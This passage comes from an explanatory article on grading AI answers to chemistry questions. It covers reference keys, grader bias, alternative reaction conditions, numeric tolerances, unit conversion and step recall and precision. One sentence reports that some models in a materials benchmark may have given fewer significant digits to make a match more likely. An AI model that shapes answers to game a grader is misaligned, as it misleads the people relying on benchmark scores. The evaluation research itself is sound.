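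Guo and colleagues also measure how much credit models lose because of earlier mistakes. They ask the same subquestions in three ways: all at once, one at a time with the model's own earlier answers, and one at a time with the correct result of the previous step. With images, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.8%, 59.4% and 64.9%, respectively. The rubric was the same each time, so a low score on a long problem does not necessarily mean the model could not do the individual steps.

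### How the key changes the grader's judgement

A key can give the grader knowledge it lacks. The most detailed test comes from physics. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, collected 1,151 school and textbook questions with responses from GPT-3.5. Three human markers scored each response, and the majority mark served as the standard. Five models then graded the responses without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. A model made the false solutions by altering the correct answers, for example by flipping a sign or introducing a factor-of-ten error.

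The table gives the average error as a fraction of the available marks. The individual human markers averaged 0.051.

| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Mean of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

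Correct solutions helped every grader, but apparently only with responses that contained mistakes. On the 652 responses that deserved full marks, the error of the mean mark was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with one. This implies that the error on the other 499 fell from about 0.19 to about 0.08. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since Yeadon and colleagues told the graders to be strict when supplying a solution.

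False solutions made every grader much less accurate than having no solution. Many correct responses received almost no marks because they differed from the false solution, even though the researchers had told the graders to credit clearly correct alternative methods. The graders still ranked the responses fairly well. The correlation between their mean mark and the human marks fell only from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with a false one.

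Older graders followed the key less reliably. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 graders would still mark according to the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o did so 98.5% of the time with the original references but only 49.8% of the time with randomly chosen wrong ones. It often rejected a response that matched the wrong reference because the reference contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's rate fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A grader that follows the key is more predictable, but it also repeats the key's mistakes.

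A key may help a grader mostly by supplying the official answer rather than detailed marking criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects, including chemistry. Six inexpensive models graded responses to 12 questions. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose by 7% of full marks without the official answer.

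But graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Six graders with the same key could all fail Answer B for the same reason. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models agreed with each other on law essay grades far more than human examiners did (0.77 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). The language models' agreement fell to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the reference answer.

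Grading also depends on whether the key is the only correct answer, as with a percent yield, or one of several, as with a procedure for making aspirin. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests both cases, though not in chemistry. For questions with one correct answer, supplying that answer raised the grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, where guessing scores 0.5. When the task was to find errors in summaries of articles, supplying one good summary in place of the article did not help (0.552, against 0.565 with neither the summary nor the article). The grader tended to mark correct sentences as errors because they were not in the good summary.

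*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern on general questions. Of 624 answers, a grader using references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On such questions, a match with the key is much better evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it is wrong. A match is probably weaker evidence for a procedure, because a long response such as C can match the key almost everywhere and still fail.

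Giving the grader several acceptable answers should help B. In *MORQA* (2025), a study of medical questions, using more than one expert answer generally raised the correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points. The gain was inconsistent on a set of questions about skin conditions, possibly because the experts' answers varied so much.

Some researchers want a response to match the key's reasoning as well as its answer. Peking University's SUPERChem compares a model's reasoning with checkpoints in an expert's solution to each of 500 chemistry questions. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think followed the checkpoints less closely than models with similar accuracy, which the team attributes to shortcuts. A model that took another valid route would also lose credit.

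### Do graders favour long answers or their own style?

Studies outside science have found that model graders favor longer answers and answers from their own model family. There is less evidence on scientific answers, but Lin found neither bias when graders had the rubric. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but this pattern did not hold between models, so Lin does not attribute it to length. The full study covered only 24 questions, few of them in chemistry.

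*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) did find some favouritism. Half of its 80 tasks are in chemistry and physics, and the rest are in finance and consulting. The grader sees one response and one criterion at a time, without the original question, and answers yes or no. The researchers calculated how much each grader overrated or underrated three models compared with human experts, then used the gap between the most and least favoured models as the measure of favouritism. Letting graders reason for longer generally brought them closer to the experts but also widened this gap, usually in favour of OpenAI's o3. By choosing a suitable grader, the researchers kept the gap to 1% or less.

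Both graders in LabOPBench were also among the tested models, which allows another check on whether graders favour their own answers. On a set of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's answers scored 41.7% when it graded them itself and 45.2% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Gemini's answers scored 40.2% when it graded them itself and 37.8% when GPT-5.5 did. Across all eight models, Gemini graded 0.9 points higher on average, so GPT-5.5 shows no sign of favouring itself and Gemini shows at most a slight one. In ChemArgus, GPT-5.6-Sol also graded its own answers, and with images it came last of seven models on whole problems.

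## What if other reaction conditions would also work?

The aspirin key lists phosphoric acid and a water bath at 80 °C because one chemist used them. Other acids and heating methods also give aspirin, but the key doesn't list them. If Answer B uses sulfuric acid and a steam bath, a grader can tell from the key that B is different, but not whether B would work.

Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, describe the same gap in databases of published reactions. A solvent that nobody has reported using with a particular pair of starting materials is untested and may be suitable, but key matching counts it as wrong.

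The best conditions can also depend on what the chemist wants. Liu and colleagues gave QFANG the same reaction twice with different goals. The reaction was an amide coupling, in which a coupling reagent makes a carboxylic acid more reactive so that it joins to an amine. The acid was chiral, so the conditions also had to avoid converting it into a mixture of its two mirror-image forms. When they asked for cost-efficient reagents, QFANG proposed the coupling reagent EDCI with the additive HOBt and a reaction time of 16 hours. When they asked for the highest purity regardless of cost, it proposed HATU with the base DIPEA and 2 hours. HATU costs more than twice as much per gram as EDCI ($70.8 against $30.4).

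Liu and colleagues consider both procedures chemically valid. A patent would normally give only one, probably without explaining the choice. If the patent's chemists had used EDCI and HOBt, the HATU answer would have the wrong coupling reagent, additive and time.

### Lessons from condition prediction

Researchers faced this problem in condition prediction before they asked language models for whole procedures. In this task, a model is given the starting materials and the product and must predict the catalyst, solvents and reagents, and often the temperature. The answer key is the set of conditions the database lists for that reaction.

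Gao, Struble and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning To Predict Suitable Conditions for Organic Reactions*, trained a neural network on about 10 million reactions from Reaxys. At least one of its ten best suggestions closely matched the recorded catalyst, solvent and reagent for 69.6% of test reactions, and matched a single ingredient for 80–90%. The predicted temperature was within 20 °C of the recorded one in 60–70% of cases. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization*, a review, reports that the network's top three suggestions included the published conditions about half the time.

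Ball, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting reaction conditions*, explain that a "close" match depended on a measure of solvent similarity and a comparison of the reagents' structural features. They also show why exact matching is too crude. If the database lists ethanol, a model that suggests methanol, a very similar solvent, gets the same zero as one that suggests toluene, which is quite different. In one case they describe, a model suggested conditions that were in the original publication but missing from the database.

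A high match rate may also mean only that a model has learned what chemists usually do. Beker and colleagues tested this on Suzuki couplings, in which a palladium catalyst joins two fragments. They collected 16,748 published examples in which one fragment carried bromine and the other boron. Chemists had used the same palladium source in more than half of them and a carbonate base in nearly 70%. The researchers sorted solvents into six classes and bases into seven, then compared several models with a rule that always suggests the most popular combinations.

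The table shows how often the recorded combination was among the first one, two or three suggestions.

| Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular combinations | 25.1% | 44.7% | 59.4% |
| Gao and colleagues' network | 38.7% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Rel-GAT, a network developed for coupling reactions | 39.6% | 53.6% | 62.6% |

Gao and colleagues' network did better than the popularity rule on the first suggestion but worse when three suggestions were counted, even though its training data included the test reactions. Beker and colleagues conclude that none of the models did much better than popularity. That seems a little harsh for first suggestions, where the gap is about 14 percentage points.

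Another of their tests used 316 pairs of reactions in which chemists had combined the same starting materials under different conditions, with yields more than 10 percentage points apart. Gao and colleagues' network picked the higher-yielding conditions in 35.4% of pairs, the popularity rule in 43.7% and the best model in 51.3%. Random guessing would get 50%. A model can therefore match recorded conditions fairly often and still fail to identify which conditions give the higher yield.

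Later models match the records somewhat more often. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a model that also predicts amounts. *Data-driven recommendation of agents, temperature, and equivalence ratios for organic synthesis* reports "modest improvements" over both the popularity rule and copying from the most similar reaction. Ball and colleagues returned to Suzuki couplings with patent data and beat the popularity rule by changing how each reaction was represented in the model's input.

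Other researchers have gone back to the laboratory, as Beker and colleagues recommended. Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles* includes a report that an algorithm working with a robot found general conditions that doubled the yields of difficult couplings. A grader using a key copied from earlier papers would mark those better conditions wrong. In *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules*, Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,000 small-scale automated experiments from the drug company Roche and published the data.

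Chemists' habits also change. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions* (2022), Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues used a company's laboratory notebooks to study another palladium-catalysed reaction. The chemists' preferred conditions shifted so much over time that the researchers recommend periodically retraining models that predict reaction conditions. For the same reason, an old key may penalise a model for suggesting what chemists now prefer.

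### When is exact match a lower bound?

Solid-state chemists make many inorganic materials by mixing powders, called precursors, and heating them until they react. They can often choose between precursors; the lithium in an oxide, for example, can come from lithium carbonate or lithium hydroxide. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* (van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 study that scored predicted precursors by whether they exactly matched the one recipe on record. The researchers who ran that study called the result a lower bound, but also warned that models might have seen the recipes in training.

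If every matching answer works, and some of the others do too, then

share that works = m + (1 − m) × w

where m is the share of answers that match the key and w is the share of the remaining answers that would work. Since w cannot be negative, the true share is at least m.

But a lower bound for each model doesn't show which model is better. Suppose model X matches the key on 40% of questions and 10% of its other answers would work, so 46% of its answers would work in total (40 + 6). Model Y matches the key on 35%, but 40% of its other answers would work, for a total of 61% (35 + 26). Exact match ranks X first, although more of Y's answers would work.

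The bound also depends on answers that match the key being good. That is a reasonable assumption for a list of precursors if the question is only whether the list is suitable, but it is less safe for a whole procedure scored by its resemblance to the key, as Answer C shows. A model that remembers a published recipe may also match the key without being able to choose precursors for a new material. Van Tilborg and colleagues think current benchmarks may mostly measure this kind of rediscovery, so they tested a model against 240 syntheses of their own instead.

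### Marking each condition separately

One response is to give credit for each condition separately, so that an answer with the recorded solvent but a different base earns something. This produces much higher scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a model, *Reacon*, on patent reactions to fill six fields: one catalyst, two solvents and three reagents. Its first choices for the separate fields were right 81% of the time on average, but its first choice for the complete set matched the record for only 44.5% of reactions.

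Many of the fields are also easy. Most of the reactions need no catalyst, so leaving that field empty is usually correct. The popularity rule was right about the catalyst 91% of the time.

A more serious problem is that conditions affect each other. Suppose a question asks for the solvent, base and temperature of a simple amide coupling, and these two sets both work:

- dichloromethane, triethylamine, 0 °C
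- DMSO, DIPEA, 25 °C

Suppose a response proposes DMSO, triethylamine and 0 °C. Each choice is fine in one of the two sets, but pure DMSO freezes at about 18 °C, so the chemist would have a solid that can't be stirred.

If the key contains only the first set, this response earns two marks out of three, for its base and temperature, while the second set earns none even though it works. Adding the second set to the key makes the grading worse if the grader still marks each field separately, because the response proposing the frozen mixture then earns full marks.

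The two solvents, two bases and two temperatures make eight combinations. The two with DMSO at 0 °C fail, and the other six would probably work. A grader that accepts any listed value in each field passes all eight, including the two that fail, while a grader that accepts only the two complete sets of conditions in the key rejects four of the six that would probably work.

Freezing is easy to spot. *Conditional Variational AutoEncoder to Predict Suitable Conditions for Hydrogenation Reactions* gives another case, a solvent that reacts with the starting materials and produces by-products. Models that predict reaction conditions often account for such dependence between conditions by predicting the ingredients in sequence. Gao and colleagues' network predicts the catalyst first and uses it to predict the solvents, reagents and temperature. Sun and colleagues' model predicts the temperature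 only after the ingredients. A grader that marks each field separately ignores this dependence.

### Accepting more than one answer

The simplest remedy is to write several keys, each a working procedure, and accept a response that matches any one of them as a whole. If the aspirin benchmark included Chemistry LibreTexts' procedure as a second key, Answer B would pass. But alternative procedures are hard to find. In Beker and colleagues' collection, only 1,037 of the 16,748 reactions, about 6%, shared their starting materials and product with another entry that used different conditions. After the researchers grouped similar solvents and bases, the number fell to 511.

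Laboratory screens can supply more alternative conditions. Ball and colleagues list one data set of 5,760 Suzuki reactions and another of 960 amide couplings, in which chemists tried many conditions on the same starting materials. But such sets cover few types of reaction, and each alternative requires an experiment. For other reactions, an expert has to supply the alternatives and will probably miss some.

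Wang and colleagues treat reaction conditions in the same class as interchangeable, so a response earns credit for naming any set in the right class. They give each ingredient one or more of 31 labels, such as "alcohol", "transition metal", "oxidizer" or "acid". Two sets of conditions belong to the same class if their catalysts share a label (or neither has a catalyst) and their solvents and reagents share at least two labels, or all of them if there are only one or two to compare.

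| Method and marking | First suggestion | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity rule, exact match | 36.0% | 56.2% | 73.0% |
| Reacon, exact match | 44.5% | 63.5% | 78.6% |
| Popularity rule, same class | 54.0% | 79.6% | 91.9% |
| Reacon, same class | 65.7% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Grading by class raised every method's score, including the popularity rule's, but it also widened Reacon's lead on the first suggestion from 8.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Scores rose more on 100 reactions from recently published routes to 12 drug molecules. Reacon's first three suggestions contained the exact conditions for 39% of these reactions and the right class for 85%. Some mismatches were as small as tetrahydrofuran in place of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, a closely related solvent.

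Phosphoric and sulfuric acid would both be labelled "acid", so B's catalyst would earn credit. But sodium hydride and sodium hydroxide would probably also fall in the same class, because both are ionic and contain an alkali metal, which gives them at least two labels in common. String comparison also penalises this substitution too lightly.

The classes can also be too narrow. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, chemists had oxidised an alcohol to a ketone with the oxidant TPAP. Reacon's top two classes contained the Dess–Martin and Swern oxidations, both proven, high-yielding methods for this step. The response still counted as a miss because TPAP was in the fourth class. Changing the grouping rules changed the scores a lot, so a benchmark that uses classes has to publish its rules and have chemists check them.

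Even a very small allowance can let a wrong answer pass. Sun and colleagues ignore whether water is present when they compare a prediction with the key, because their data record water inconsistently. In the aspirin preparation, water added at the start would destroy the acetic anhydride.

**Permitted ranges.** A key can give a range for temperature or time instead of a single value. Allowing 20 °C on either side of the aspirin key's 80 °C would accept Bellevue College's 75 °C and B's steam bath, which is at most about 100 °C, and reject C's 27 °C. But whoever sets the range has to know how much each condition can change before the reaction suffers, and that may depend on the other conditions. In the amide example, 0 °C is a good temperature in one solvent and useless in the other.

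Condition-prediction studies often let the model make k suggestions and count a success if any of them matches, a measure called top-k accuracy. This helps a model that knows several good methods and ranks the recorded one third, but it also helps a model that guesses. With six classes of solvent, three suggestions cover half the possibilities, and in Beker and colleagues' test the popularity rule included the recorded class 75.5% of the time.

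It suits whole procedures even less. A model that offered both A and C for the aspirin question would pass because of A, and the chemist would still have to decide which to follow. LabOPBench's graders avoid this by scoring only the first substantive answer, but then a model loses credit if it puts a different working method first.

### Asking a narrower question

Benchmark writers can add constraints to a question until only one answer works, instead of widening the key. In the aspirin question, they could specify that the laboratory's only acid is 85% phosphoric acid and its only heat source is a water bath. Marking B wrong would then be justified, because B ignores what the chemist has available.

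Constraints seldom rule out as many alternatives as the question writer hopes. Asking for a "cost-efficient" reagent favours EDCI over HATU in the amide coupling but still allows other cheap reagents. Naming EDCI and asking only for the additive gets closer to one answer, although Oxyma could often replace HOBt. Each constraint also gives away part of the solution, and once the question specifies the reagent, solvent and temperature, the model no longer has to plan the reaction.

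The last option is to show the model a faulty procedure and ask what is wrong with it, as Laurent and colleagues do in biology. If the model is given Answer C in full and told that the flask still contained mostly salicylic acid, the expected answer is that the bath was too cold. It no longer matters that sulfuric acid would also have worked, because the model isn't choosing a catalyst. The question must include the full procedure, because otherwise a missing catalyst, or anhydride spoiled by moisture, would explain the unreacted acid just as well.

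Fault-finding questions therefore come closest to having one right answer, if the question writer has checked that the planted error causes the reported result. But they only test diagnosis, and a model that can recognize that a water bath was too cold may still be unable to write a working procedure from scratch.

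## How are numbers and units checked?

Whether a water bath is too cold depends on one number and its unit, and most steps of a procedure contain at least one such pair. To grade Answer C's 80 °F against the aspirin key's 80 °C, a grader has to do five things:

1. Find the quantity, which means picking out "80" from the other numbers in the response.
2. Read its unit, °F.
3. Convert it to the key's unit: (80 − 32) × 5/9 = 26.7 °C.
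4. Compare it with the key. The difference is 53.3 °C, and the grader needs a tolerance to decide whether that is too much.
5. Confirm that the figure describes the bath during the reaction, and not a drying oven or a melting point.

A grader that skips the second and third steps compares 80 with 80 and passes Answer C. It also fails Answer A, which gives the right temperature as 353 K.

### Finding the right number

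*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, has unusually detailed rules for finding a number. Its grader looks first for an answer in a box, then for a line beginning "answer" or "final answer", then for the last equation, and finally for the last number. It joins digits separated by a space or comma, removes any stated uncertainty, and converts different spellings of a unit to one form.

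An earlier version of the grader misjudged several ordinary formats, including "2.956 mm Al", where the name of a material follows the unit, and "Gy/100 MU", where the unit contains a number. Chemists use both formats, as in "5.4 g Ac₂O" for acetic anhydride or a solubility in "g/100 mL".

Rules like these work for a question with one numerical answer, but not for a whole procedure. If a response ended with the melting point of aspirin, a rule that takes the last number would extract 135. Searching for the key's figure is no safer. If the correct amount is 5.0 mL of acetic anhydride, a response that used 5.0 mL of water and 2.0 mL of acetic anhydride would still match. The grader has to link each number to a substance and a step. QFANG's typed actions do this, but a program must first convert the prose into them correctly.

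Even a matching unit doesn't guarantee a matching quantity. The gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose, both equal one joule per kilogram. The gray measures absorbed energy, while the sievert also accounts for how harmful the radiation is, so *MedPhysBench* treats them as different quantities. Similarly, 53 mmol of acetic acid isn't equivalent to 53 mmol of acetic anhydride.

### How close is close enough?

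An absolute tolerance allows the response, x, to lie a fixed distance a from the key, k:

|x − k| ≤ a

A relative tolerance allows a fixed fraction r of the key:

|x − k| ≤ r × |k|

A relative tolerance is convenient because the same 5% can apply to milligrams and kilograms. But it makes sense only when zero on the scale means none of the quantity. This is true of grams but not of degrees Celsius, because 0 °C is the freezing point of water.

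The error that a 5% tolerance allows in a temperature depends on the unit. At 25 °C it allows 1.25 degrees, but if the same temperature is written as 298 K, it allows about 15 degrees. At 0 °C, the temperature of an ice bath, it allows no error, so a response of 1 °C fails. In kelvin, the same rule would allow nearly 14 degrees.

The table shows the results of applying five rules to three answers for the aspirin bath, where the key is 80 °C. A chemist would pass the first two answers and fail the third.

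| Rule | A's 353 K | Bellevue College's 75 °C | C's 80 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore units, within 5% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Convert to °C, within 5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Convert to K, within 5% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Convert to K, within 20% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Convert to °C, within 20 degrees | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Ignoring units gives the wrong grade every time. Answer C can still pass after a correct conversion, because 80 °F is 300 K, only 15% below the key's 353 K. Two of the rules grade all three answers correctly, although a 5% tolerance in kelvin would reject Answer B if its steam bath reached 100 °C.

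Temperature changes need a different conversion from temperature readings. Cooling a flask by 10 °C means cooling it by 10 K, but a program that treats the 10 as a reading will convert it to 283 K.

A relative tolerance suits pH no better, because each pH unit is a tenfold change in acidity. A tolerance of five per cent allows 0.1 units at pH 2, a change of about a quarter in acidity, but 0.6 units at pH 12, a fourfold change. An absolute tolerance would allow the same change in acidity at both, but often the chemist only needs the pH to be low enough. In Answer B, hydrochloric acid brings aspirin back out of solution. If the key were pH 2, then pH 1 would work just as well, but at pH 4 much of the aspirin would stay dissolved as its salt.

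Equivalents do have a true zero, but the right tolerance still depends on what the reagent does. If the key lists 3.7 equivalents of acetic anhydride, a 5% tolerance accepts about 3.5 to 3.9, but 3.0 or 4.5 equivalents should also give aspirin. Some other reactions need a much narrower range. When a chemist wants to change only one of a molecule's two identical reactive groups, 1.0 and 2.0 equivalents of the reagent can give different products.

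A 5% tolerance on the aspirin key's 15 minutes of heating is 45 seconds, which is far too strict. Heating for 20 minutes would do no harm, but heating for only two might leave much of the acid unreacted. For a 16-hour reaction, the tolerance is 48 minutes, which is still stricter than most chemists would be.

A grader can combine the two tolerances by accepting whichever allows more:

|x − k| ≤ max(a, r × |k|)

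This fixes the problem at zero, but someone still has to choose a and r for each kind of quantity, and the formula can't express a limit that applies in only one direction.

### One amount written four ways

The key gives the acetic anhydride as 5.0 mL, 5.4 g, 53 mmol and 3.7 equivalents. These all describe the same amount, and a response might include only one of them. The calculation is:

- 5.0 mL × 1.08 g/mL = 5.4 g
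- 5.4 g ÷ 102.1 g/mol = 0.053 mol, or 53 mmol
- 53 mmol ÷ 14.5 mmol = 3.7 equivalents

The first line needs the density of acetic anhydride, and the second needs its molar mass (the mass of one mole). The third needs the moles of salicylic acid, which appear in a different part of the procedure. An ordinary unit converter can turn millilitres into litres, but it can't turn millilitres into grams without the substance's density. Five millilitres of 85% phosphoric acid, for example, weighs about 8.4 g.

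Rounding in the key can also cause a correct answer to fail. The last result is 3.65 equivalents before it is rounded to 3.7. A response of 3.65 is 1.4% away from 3.7, so it would fail under ChemBench's default tolerance of 1%. The tolerance should be at least as wide as the rounding in the key.

If the question doesn't fix the scale, it is better to compare equivalents than masses. A response that uses 4.0 g of salicylic acid and 10 mL of anhydride describes the same preparation as a key that lists 2.0 g and 5 mL, at twice the scale.

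**Checking a response against itself.** Because the four figures depend on each other, a grader can also test whether they agree. For a pure substance,

mass = moles × molar mass

Suppose a key gives only 2.0 g of salicylic acid and 3.7 equivalents of anhydride. A response includes both figures but converts 2.0 g to 1.45 mmol, which is ten times too little, and from that calculates that the chemist should add 0.51 mL of anhydride. A grader that compares only the figures in the key finds no error. But the flask contains 14.5 mmol of salicylic acid and only 0.37 equivalents of anhydride, so more than 60% of the acid can't react. Dividing 2.0 g by 138.1 g/mol reveals the mistake.

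This check also works for substances the key doesn't mention, such as B's sulfuric acid, and can reveal errors in the key itself. Procedures in *Organic Syntheses* give enough figures for the check, but a brief procedure may give only one figure for each substance, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

A response could use far too little anhydride and still convert its mass to moles correctly, so agreement between the figures doesn't show that the amount is suitable. The check can also wrongly flag correct figures for solutions if the grader doesn't allow for the water. A 0.42 g portion of 85% phosphoric acid contains about 3.6 mmol of the acid, but dividing the whole mass by the molar mass gives 4.3 mmol.

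### Vague values, ranges and percentages

Chemists often leave numbers out. "Room temperature" usually means about 20–25 °C, so a grader could accept anything from 15 to 30 °C. The ranges that Vaucher and colleagues used in 2021 match "room temperature" with 25 °C because both fall between 10 and 40 °C. But fixed boundaries also count 10 and 40 °C as a match and 39 and 41 °C as a mismatch.

"Overnight" usually means about 12 to 18 hours, and may reflect when the chemist went home more than how long the reaction took. A response that says "stir for 3 hours, or until no starting material remains" is far from a key value of 16 hours, but it may be the better instruction because it tells the chemist when to stop.

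The aspirin key's five drops of phosphoric acid come to roughly 0.25 mL, or 0.25 equivalents. Drop size varies with the dropper and the liquid, so a grader should accept 0.2 or 0.3 mL. "A few drops" is even less definite. This imprecision matters little for this catalyst but could matter a lot for a reagent that the reaction consumes.

If a response gives a range, a sensible rule is to require the whole range to lie inside the accepted one. If the key accepts 70–100 °C, then "75–85 °C" should pass. "20–100 °C" should fail even though it includes the key's 80 °C, because a chemist who chose the lower end would get little aspirin. *MedPhysBench* treats any range as a format error, which is reasonable for a calculation with one answer but would reject many normal laboratory instructions.

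Percentages need a stated basis. Commercial 85% phosphoric acid contains 85 g of acid in 100 g of solution, or about 14.6 mol/L. A grader that took it to mean 85 g in 100 mL would calculate 8.7 mol/L, about 40% less. Ethanol percentages often refer to volume. The difference between grams per 100 g and grams per 100 mL is usually small for dilute solutions in water, but for concentrated ones the key should specify the basis.

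*MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a materials science benchmark, marks some calculated answers wrong if they have an unsuitable number of significant digits. It reports that some models gave fewer digits, possibly to make a match more likely. In a chemistry procedure, such a rule would mark "5 mL" of anhydride wrong if the key were "5.0 mL", even though the difference is unimportant when the anhydride is in excess.

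### What do current benchmarks allow?

*QCBench* grades answers to quantitative chemistry questions with a strict verifier, a small language model called xVerify, and with a program that has a tolerance, which the researchers added because experimental data and rounding make small differences acceptable. But the program's default tolerance is one part in a million. The key for Bellevue College's percent-yield question is 67.9%, while an unrounded calculation gives 67.93%. The more precise answer would fail because it differs from the key by about one part in 2,000.

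Baranwal and Vyas are much more lenient in ChemPro. They allow a difference of up to 10% of the average of the response and the key:

|x − k| ≤ 0.1 × (|k| + |x|)/2

This treats the two numbers symmetrically, but only an answer of zero passes when the key is zero. The questions specify the unit, and the score depends on the number in the final answer, so a response with the right digits and the wrong unit, like C, would apparently pass.

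A wider tolerance may change scores little when the answer is a calculation. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models solve atmospheric science problems by writing code. They graded the answers to 670 problems with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Going from 5% to 20% raised the six models' scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro rising from 60.0% to 61.9%. Most of the wrong answers were off by more than 20%. The tolerance probably matters more for reaction conditions, where a response can differ from the key without being wrong.

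Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, in *SciPredict*, avoid a general tolerance altogether. Their benchmark, from the company Scale AI, has 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and 28% of them ask for a number. For each of these, experts set a lower limit L and an upper limit U based on the precision of the measurement and how much the result normally varies. A response is correct if

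L ≤ x ≤ U

Reviewers check that each accepted range is wide enough to hit realistically but narrow enough that a near-random guess would not pass. Across all question types, models scored between 14% and 26%, while human experts scored about 20%. Numerical questions were generally the hardest for the models.

The same method would suit procedures because the upper and lower limits can be different distances from the key. For the aspirin question, where the key is 80 °C, an expert could accept a bath from 70 to 100 °C.

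In November 2026, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry questions. In some, the model must predict a measured property, such as how fast liver enzymes break down a compound. An exact prediction earns full marks, and one that is twice or half the measured value earns half marks, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026).

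Grading by ratio makes sense for properties that can vary a thousandfold between compounds, but it would be a poor rule for the temperature of a water bath. An answer of 40 °C would earn half marks against a key of 80 °C, even though the reaction might be far too slow at 40 °C.

Numerical predictions account for only 8.92% of the credit in MedChemBench. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 47.02% of that share, the best of 11 models. Perfect predictions would have added less than five points to its overall score of 83.33%, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a model predicts numbers. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that many of these items test agreement with a measurement from a single earlier study.

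The table shows what each rule would do with a key of 80, ignoring units.

| Benchmark | Rule | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| *QCBench* | Within one part in a million by default | 79.99992–80.00008 |
| ChemBench | Within 1% by default | 79.2–80.8 |
| AtmosCoder-Bench (Ran and colleagues) | Within 5% | 76–84 |
| ChemPro (Baranwal and Vyas) | Within 10% of the average of response and key | 72.4–88.4 |
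| SciPredict (Sehwag and colleagues) | Within limits set by experts | Depends on the question |
| MedChemBench | Partial credit by ratio | 80 for full marks; 40 or 160 for half |

### How often do graders misread units?

Researchers have published few measurements of how often graders misjudge numbers and units, and none gives a reliable error rate for laboratory procedures. The list of formats in *MedPhysBench* shows what can go wrong, but not how often. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by changing one unit in each of a set of correct procedures, as in Answer C, and counting how many the grader still passes. They could also rewrite correct values in other units, as in Answer A, and count how many it fails.

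Some benchmarks reduce the risk by using software to check numbers, as Guo and colleagues do. *ChemLabs on ChemO* includes numerical tolerance checks in its rubric grading. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instead lets a model grader call a unit-conversion tool.

In one of its examples, the key gives the energy of a molecular orbital as 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole, and the response gives −7.00 kJ/mol. The grader drops the minus sign and sends 7.0 kJ/mol to the tool, which returns 4.37 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. The grader correctly marks the response wrong, but if the response had been −8.78 kJ/mol, the same mistake would have produced a match, even though the response and the key have opposite signs.

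## What happens to omitted steps and added material?

Answer D has no wrong numbers or units, but it omits the step of destroying the excess acetic anhydride before filtering the mixture. A grader who looks for each of the key's steps in the response will reliably find this omission, while one who only looks for the response's steps in the key may miss it.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the key that appears in the response. Precision is the share of the response that the key supports.

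recall = matched steps ÷ steps in the key

precision = matched steps ÷ steps in the response

Answer E, a fifth response, copies the key but adds 5 mL of water to the flask before heating. The water would use up the acetic anhydride, so little aspirin would form. The table is based on the ten-line version of the key, with steps matched in any order. Other names and units for the same thing count as matches, as does B's "recrystallise from ethyl acetate" for "recrystallise".

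| Answer | Would a chemist pass it? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| B | Yes | 7/10 | 7/13 |
| C | No | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| D | No | 9/10 | 9/9 |
| E | No | 10/10 | 10/11 |

E gets full marks on recall alone, as D does on precision alone. Researchers often combine the two measures as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). On F1, D and E both score about 0.95 and C scores 0.90, while B scores 0.61 although it works.

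*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), from biology, is the clearest example of measuring both omissions and additions. It converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts two steps as matching if their similarity is at least 0.7. It reports step recall and step precision separately, along with the same two measures for 64 keywords from each text. But a similarity threshold may miss small, important differences. "Heat at 80 °F" would probably match "Heat at 80 °C", and D's "Wash with cold water" might be similar enough to "Quench with water" to hide the omission.

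### The direction of matching

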